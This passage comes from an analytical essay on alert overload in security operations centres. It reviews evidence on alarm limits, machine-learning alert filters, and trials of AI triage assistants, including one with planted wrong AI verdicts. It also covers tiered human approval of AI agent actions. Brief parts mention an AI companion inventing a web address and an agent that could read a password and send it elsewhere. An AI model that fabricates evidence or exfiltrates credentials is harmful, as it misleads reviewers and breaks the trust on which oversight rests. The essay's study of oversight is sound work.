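Judging a team by a standard set before the incident offers some protection against hindsight bias. The ICO did this when it held Capita to its own one-hour target for responding to alerts. Capita objected that the target was deliberately ambitious and purely internal, so the regulator compared it with the targets of 16 other SOC services for similar alerts. Those ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour, so Capita's target was normal. The comparison doesn't show whether other SOCs meet their targets. Capita answered only about a quarter of its P2 alerts on time, against a goal of 95%, and its competitors' real performance might also be well below what they advertise. Even so, Capita's 58-hour response was far longer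 than any of the targets.

It is harder to argue in the Irish case that the warnings only look clear in retrospect, because Hospital A and the Department of Health recognised the danger before anyone knew how the attack would end. But both organisations are cited because their caution proved justified. A hospital that reset thousands of passwords over a false alarm would not appear in any review, even if its staff had used the same judgment.

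Investigators could test for hindsight bias by showing the crucial alert to analysts from another organisation who don't know about the incident. They would mix it with other alerts of the same priority from the same day and ask the analysts to triage them at a normal pace. If most analysts escalated it, the original team probably had a problem with workload, attention or training. If most closed it, the alert was probably too weak or too vague, and hiring more people to read such alerts would do little good.

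## Trials of ways to reduce the load

After accidents such as the Milford Haven explosion, the process industries set targets for how many alarms an operator should receive. Security teams can also try to cut the number of alerts, or buy software that ranks or investigates them. Few researchers have tested any of these remedies in a controlled trial that counted missed attacks as well as time saved. Companies that sell AI assistants ran or supported the main trials of them.

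### Fewer alarms

The usual targets for alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Both class about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, as acceptable for one operator in normal running. EEMUA 191 classes up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. At one alarm every 5 seconds, as in the earlier refinery example, an operator would get 120 in that time.

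A SOC can't simply copy these numbers. An analyst who needs ten minutes for each alert and receives one every ten minutes has no spare time, so the queue will grow without limit. The definition behind the targets is more useful. Both documents reserve the word "alarm" for a signal that requires a timely response. By that rule, a detector should not alert on outdated copies of Java at a company that has decided to keep them. The targets rest mostly on control-room experience, so they are weak evidence about how many events an operator misses at a given alarm rate.

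The evidence from hospitals is better. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a medical review, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of these warnings, and 84% of the overrides seem appropriate because the risk is minor. At those rates, out of 100 warnings, doctors would accept about 10, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. Even if every acceptance were correct, they would have acted on only about 10 of the 24 warnings that deserved it.

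Nine Dutch intensive care units tested whether showing only the drug interaction warnings that matter in intensive care would help. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) published the plan in advance in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. The units switched to the new warnings one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare units that had switched with those that had not. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk drug combinations that doctors gave fell by 12–14%. Staff also properly monitored more of the combinations that patients still received, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

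This trial is good evidence that showing fewer warnings can make care safer, because the researchers counted dangerous drug combinations as well as warnings. However, four of the nine units had apparently not used such warnings before, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing them. Hospitals also have an advantage over SOCs, because attackers adapt to avoid alerts, whereas drug interactions don't change in response to warnings. A SOC that silences its low-risk alerts has to guess which of them a future attack will trigger, and its exclusions tend to stay in place long after staff have forgotten the reasons for them.

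### Filters that learn from past alerts

Software can also learn which alerts to suppress or put first. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI for alert screening, some of which reported large improvements. One system, DeepCASE, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. In a test that included data from a real company, it reduced the workload by 90.5%. Another system cut false positives in a company's logs by 53%.

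Most of the evidence comes from much less realistic tests. Only nine of the 87 studies used real SOC alerts or a working deployment. Another 65 used public benchmark datasets, and 13 had only limited or simulated data. Six of the nine were peer-reviewed tests of a new method on real alerts, and members of Ndichu's team had worked on four of those six. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment.

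Benchmark results may not carry over to real alert queues because attacks are far more common in the benchmark data. About two thirds of the filtering studies used one of two related datasets in which attacks make up roughly 20% of the records. If a filter passes on 98% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, attacks will make up 96% of what it passes on in the benchmark, but only about 9% in a queue where one alert in 1,000 is real.

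These datasets also contain raw network traffic rather than alerts, which makes the task easier. Most harmless traffic looks nothing like an attack, but a false alarm resembles one closely enough to have set off a detector. Some researchers shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets, which lets the software learn from events that happened after the ones it is tested on. A filter may also learn patterns that are specific to one network. If the company's own scanner is always harmless in the training data, the filter may treat a similar machine elsewhere as harmless when it isn't.

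The most serious objection to filters is that nobody sees the real alerts they wrongly suppress. According to Ndichu and colleagues, a filter is typically allowed to suppress at most 2% of real attacks. In the earlier example of 1,009 daily alerts, of which 9 are real, a filter within that limit could hide a real alert every five or six days.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how many of its alerts the team could already open. The five analysts in that example could open 240 alerts a day, and if they chose at random they would see about 2 of the 9 real ones. A filter that also removed 90% of the false alarms would leave about 109 alerts, so the analysts could open them all and see nearly all 9 real ones. A team that already had time for every alert would gain no coverage and would miss attacks it used to see.

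Checking the filter by hand is hard because only about one in 5,000 of the suppressed alerts would be real. A SOC could instead replay recordings of known attacks and count how many the filter hides. This takes no analyst time, so the SOC could run hundreds of such tests after every update. The tests would not show how the filter handles an attacker who imitates harmless activity, and Ndichu and colleagues found that researchers rarely test for this.

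### A trial with planted AI errors

The most informative trial so far tested ranking and AI advice together. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) studied an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

In the trial, 167 security analysts each judged 25 reported emails, five of them malicious. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The control group saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. The second group saw the emails sorted so that those the agent had labelled malicious came first, but did not know that an agent had sorted them. The third group saw the same order, along with the agent's verdicts and explanations. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the collection, so Bono changed some of its verdicts. Each analyst's set included one malicious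 email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

In normal use, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless and analysts see only the rest. Analysts in the trial judged all 25 emails, which let Bono calculate how they would have done under either arrangement. If the agent closed emails and made no mistakes, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Microsoft's own measurements suggest that the agent catches about 80% of malicious emails and that about 80% of the emails it flags as malicious are malicious. At that accuracy, analysts would find 5.0 times as many. Around four fifths of the gain came from having fewer emails to read, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

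A gain in speed was almost inevitable, because people who read mostly malicious emails find more of them per minute. The effect on missed attacks is less clear. At 80% accuracy, the agent and analysts together would catch 70% of malicious emails, while the control group caught 79%. The difference was not significant after Bono adjusted for experience, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss of ten percentage points.

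The planted errors show how the agent's verdicts affected judgment.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts correct, verdict shown | Analysts correct, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 46% | 52% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that it wrongly called harmless, while the control group missed 17%. This is the clearest measurement of automation bias in alert review. The "harmless" verdicts also stopped analysts from flagging many harmless emails. On the emails that the agent called harmless, analysts who saw the verdict could tell malicious from harmless about as well as the control group (d' of about 1.2 versus 1.3), but they needed stronger evidence to call an email malicious (criterion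 of 0.5 versus −0.3).

The analysts' trust in the agent may have been sensible. Bono told them that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct, and gave them four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. With those odds and rewards, the formula for the best criterion gives about 1.3, so the analysts should have trusted the agent even more. A company that considers a missed attack 100 times as bad as a false alarm would want a criterion well below zero. Telling analysts to be vigilant is therefore unlikely to be enough if their targets and pay reward something else.

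Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent labels harmless, because analysts tend to agree with the label. But they still caught 54% of the malicious emails planted among them. Out of 100 malicious emails, the agent would flag 80, and analysts would confirm about 70 of those. If analysts also read the emails labelled harmless, they would find about 11 more.

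The extra reading takes a lot of time. The paper gives the times per email in seconds, but they match the reported total only if they are in minutes. If so, analysts spent under 4 minutes for each malicious email they found among the flagged ones, and would spend about 70 minutes for each one they found among the rest. If malicious emails were as rare as in Microsoft's original sample, finding each extra one would take about two hours, or $120 at $60 an hour. Many companies might consider this a good price, since the attack on Ireland's health service began with one such email. But they would probably catch more for the same money by hiding the agent's verdict, since the control group caught 83% of the same emails.

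### Other controlled trials

Two other trials measured both speed and accuracy. Ndichu and colleagues describe one, an earlier Microsoft trial in which 149 novices used the company's Security Copilot assistant. They worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate than novices without it. Participants knew whether they had the assistant, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Cloud Security Alliance (2025) tested an assistant from Dropzone AI, which supported the study but, according to the Alliance, had no influence on its content. Analysts with the assistant were 45% faster and 22% more accurate on one alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the other. Reports by analysts who worked by hand became 27% less detailed as the study went on. The Alliance takes this as a sign that the assistant protects against fatigue, but the analysts working by hand may have learned how much detail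 the task required.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they used only escalated alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding" in this trial. The results are good evidence that an assistant helps people work through a confirmed problem, but they don't show what happens when the assistant makes the most dangerous kind of mistake, dismissing a real attack.

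### Assistants in working SOCs

Field studies can show whether analysts use an assistant. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31% of the questions, analysts wanted help understanding or writing a command, and they typically pasted one in and asked what it did. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, and 11% were about code.

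The assistant probably removed little of the load. Even in the busiest months, the whole group asked just over 30 questions a day. One person asked about 600 of the questions, and 34 of the 45 people used the assistant only occasionally. The researchers did not measure speed or accuracy.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves. *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary by CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved, goes further and says analysts preferred to work this way. But the model had no access to the security operations centre's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. It could hardly have judged an alert, so the study can't show whether analysts would have let it do so.

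Banstola and colleagues gave analysts at the university SOC an AI companion that looked up the facts they had been copying between systems, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the companion | Analyst's own estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
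| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex |

The researchers estimate that the companion saved these three analysts 30–50% of their time. That is plausible for two of them, but A5's times show a saving only if most of the tickets were complex. The manual times are guesses from memory, and analysts chose which tickets to give the companion. But the measured times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger.

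Checking an assistant's work adds a task, which nearly made this companion useless. In the first four weeks, analysts used it on only three tickets. It reported its findings as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup, as analysts did in their own reports. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used the companion on 48% of their tickets. Other improvements contributed to the increase, but it suggests that the format of the evidence largely determines how long checking takes. Analysts can use a screenshot to confirm that a result is genuine, but not that the companion looked in the right place.

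Analysts kept some or all of the draft text on 91% of tickets but agreed with the verdict on only 67%, so they were not approving everything. In 34 of the 36 disagreements, though, the analyst chose a less serious verdict than the companion. The analysts accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. These may all have been correct, but nobody checked them independently, and a wrong benign verdict can let an intruder stay. The companion also once invented a web address that fitted the pattern in the alert. An analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from, but this one case can't show how many inventions went unnoticed.

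Full automation would remove the work of checking, but it makes errors of its own. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that an AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors, while analysts who worked with the AI produced more readable and consistent summaries with less effort. The paper also cites a tool that explained its AI's reasoning to analysts in a working security operations centre. Few of them used it, and it did not make them more accurate.

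Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations with security operations centres and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance received the highest rating in nearly all the interviews, ahead of invented information and data leaks. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager said that when the tool works well, someone skips a review because it is easier, and skipping becomes a habit.

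These are opinions from people who volunteered to talk about AI, but a measurement from Bono's trial supports the central concern. As a safeguard, most interviewees thought that a model should raise too many alarms rather than too few and leave the final decision to a person. This would partly defeat the purpose, because some of the false alarms would go back in the queue.

### Keeping reviewers alert

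Airports have a different way to keep screeners attentive when real threats are rare. Software adds images of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real luggage, then immediately shows the screener whether they found them. Screeners therefore see threats regularly and learn from their mistakes, whereas an analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may never find out that it was a mistake.

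Security operations centers (SOCs) already use planted attacks to measure their catch rate, but raising that rate would require many more of them. The idea is promising because people in the laboratory caught far more threats after training in which threats were frequent. It is not known whether this works on a real alert queue.

The time lost is easier to estimate. Suppose 2 of the 240 alerts that the five analysts open each day are real attacks. If 10 planted attacks replaced 10 ordinary alerts, the share of attacks among the alerts they opened would rise from about 1% to 5%. This would take 100 minutes of the team's 40 hours, and the analysts would see about 4% fewer real attacks. They would still catch more real attacks overall if the practice raised the share they recognised, among those they saw, from 50% to more than about 52%. The practice could also backfire if analysts learned to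 recognise the planted attacks, or if they assumed that a real one was a test and responded slowly.

A security operations center could test whether the frequency of planted attacks affects analysts' catch rates by giving one group two a week and another group ten a day, all with immediate feedback. Each week, the second group's attacks would include the two given to the first, and the researchers would compare how often each group caught those two.

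There is even less evidence for rotation and breaks. The small Air Force experiment gives only weak support for shorter watches. Analysts at one corporate SOC swapped roles every two hours, but nobody measured whether this helped them. Nurses on the Swedish advice line made much the same decisions before and after a break.

Someone also has to cover for analysts during breaks. If an analyst is busy for 50 minutes of every hour, a ten-minute break each hour would use up all their spare time. A team that shares one queue can cover breaks more easily, provided it has some spare capacity.

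### Fewer approvals for riskier actions

Asking the people who supervise AI agents for approval only when it matters is the equivalent of shortening an alert queue. One way to do this is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | Run it and keep a log (editing a draft) | Wait a few minutes so that someone can cancel (sending a routine email) |
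| **Serious harm** | Make a backup, run it and review the result (updating customer records) | Ask first and explain the effect in plain language (deleting a production database) |

This reduces the number of decisions because some actions no longer need approval, and a backup or a delay can move others into a safer category. Claude Code's auto mode already partly works this way, letting reversible edits run without review.

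Imperfect sorting can still help. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. A developer who sees all of them and stops 13.6% of the harmful ones, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, stops fewer than one on average. If the rules send the developer only 50 requests but miss one of the five harmful ones, the developer needs to stop 17% of the other four to do as well.

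People may not become more careful when they receive fewer requests. In the closest available test, Yan's simulated day of email and payments, they had less work and roughly the same protection, but were no more careful. The test may understate what sorting could do for a busy developer, because a person who faces 1,000 prompts has more room to improve than one who faces 18.

The rules can also put an action in the wrong category. They may class reading a file as safe because it changes nothing, but an agent could read a password and send it elsewhere, which cannot be undone. A series of small, reversible changes can add up to a serious one. The rules therefore need to account for what an action makes possible as well as what it does, and an organisation should test them with harmful actions before relying on them.

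### Harder cases and fading skills

Any remedy that removes easy cases leaves people with the harder ones. Suppose 80 out of 100 alerts take 2 minutes each and the other 20 take 20 minutes each. Software that handles the 80 easy ones removes 80% of the alerts but only 29% of the work, and analysts lose the short cases that gave them some relief. A manager who cuts staff in proportion to the drop in alerts will overload the people who remain.

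Some cases that software can't settle aren't hard for a person. At the university SOC, the companion couldn't settle 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those were the same kind of alert, about a service that lets people reach a computer from outside the network. The analysts knew that students often set these up for their own projects. Recording such facts where the software can use them would remove many of the leftover cases, though someone would have to keep the notes up to date.

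The evidence on fading skills is weaker. An analyst told Thurner and colleagues that the problem would become "exponentially worse over time", and compared it with the loss of map reading. The mechanism is plausible, because junior analysts learn from routine alerts, and some interviewees thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors. There are also early signs of dependence. An analyst at the university SOC said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." But neither study tested whether analysts who depend on a tool can still work without it.

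AI could also help people build skills. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that an AI training system had made training new analysts much faster, and the analyst who relied on the companion said it left more time for analysis. These are opinions too, so they can't settle the question.

A SOC could both protect against and measure the loss of analysts' skills by having them handle a random 10% of alerts without AI. If the assistant normally cuts the time spent on alerts by 40%, this would add about 7% to the total work. Some of the unaided alerts would be planted attacks. If experienced analysts caught fewer of these each year while the difficulty stayed the same, that would be evidence that their skills were fading, and the SOC could increase the share of unaided work before it needed those skills in an emergency.
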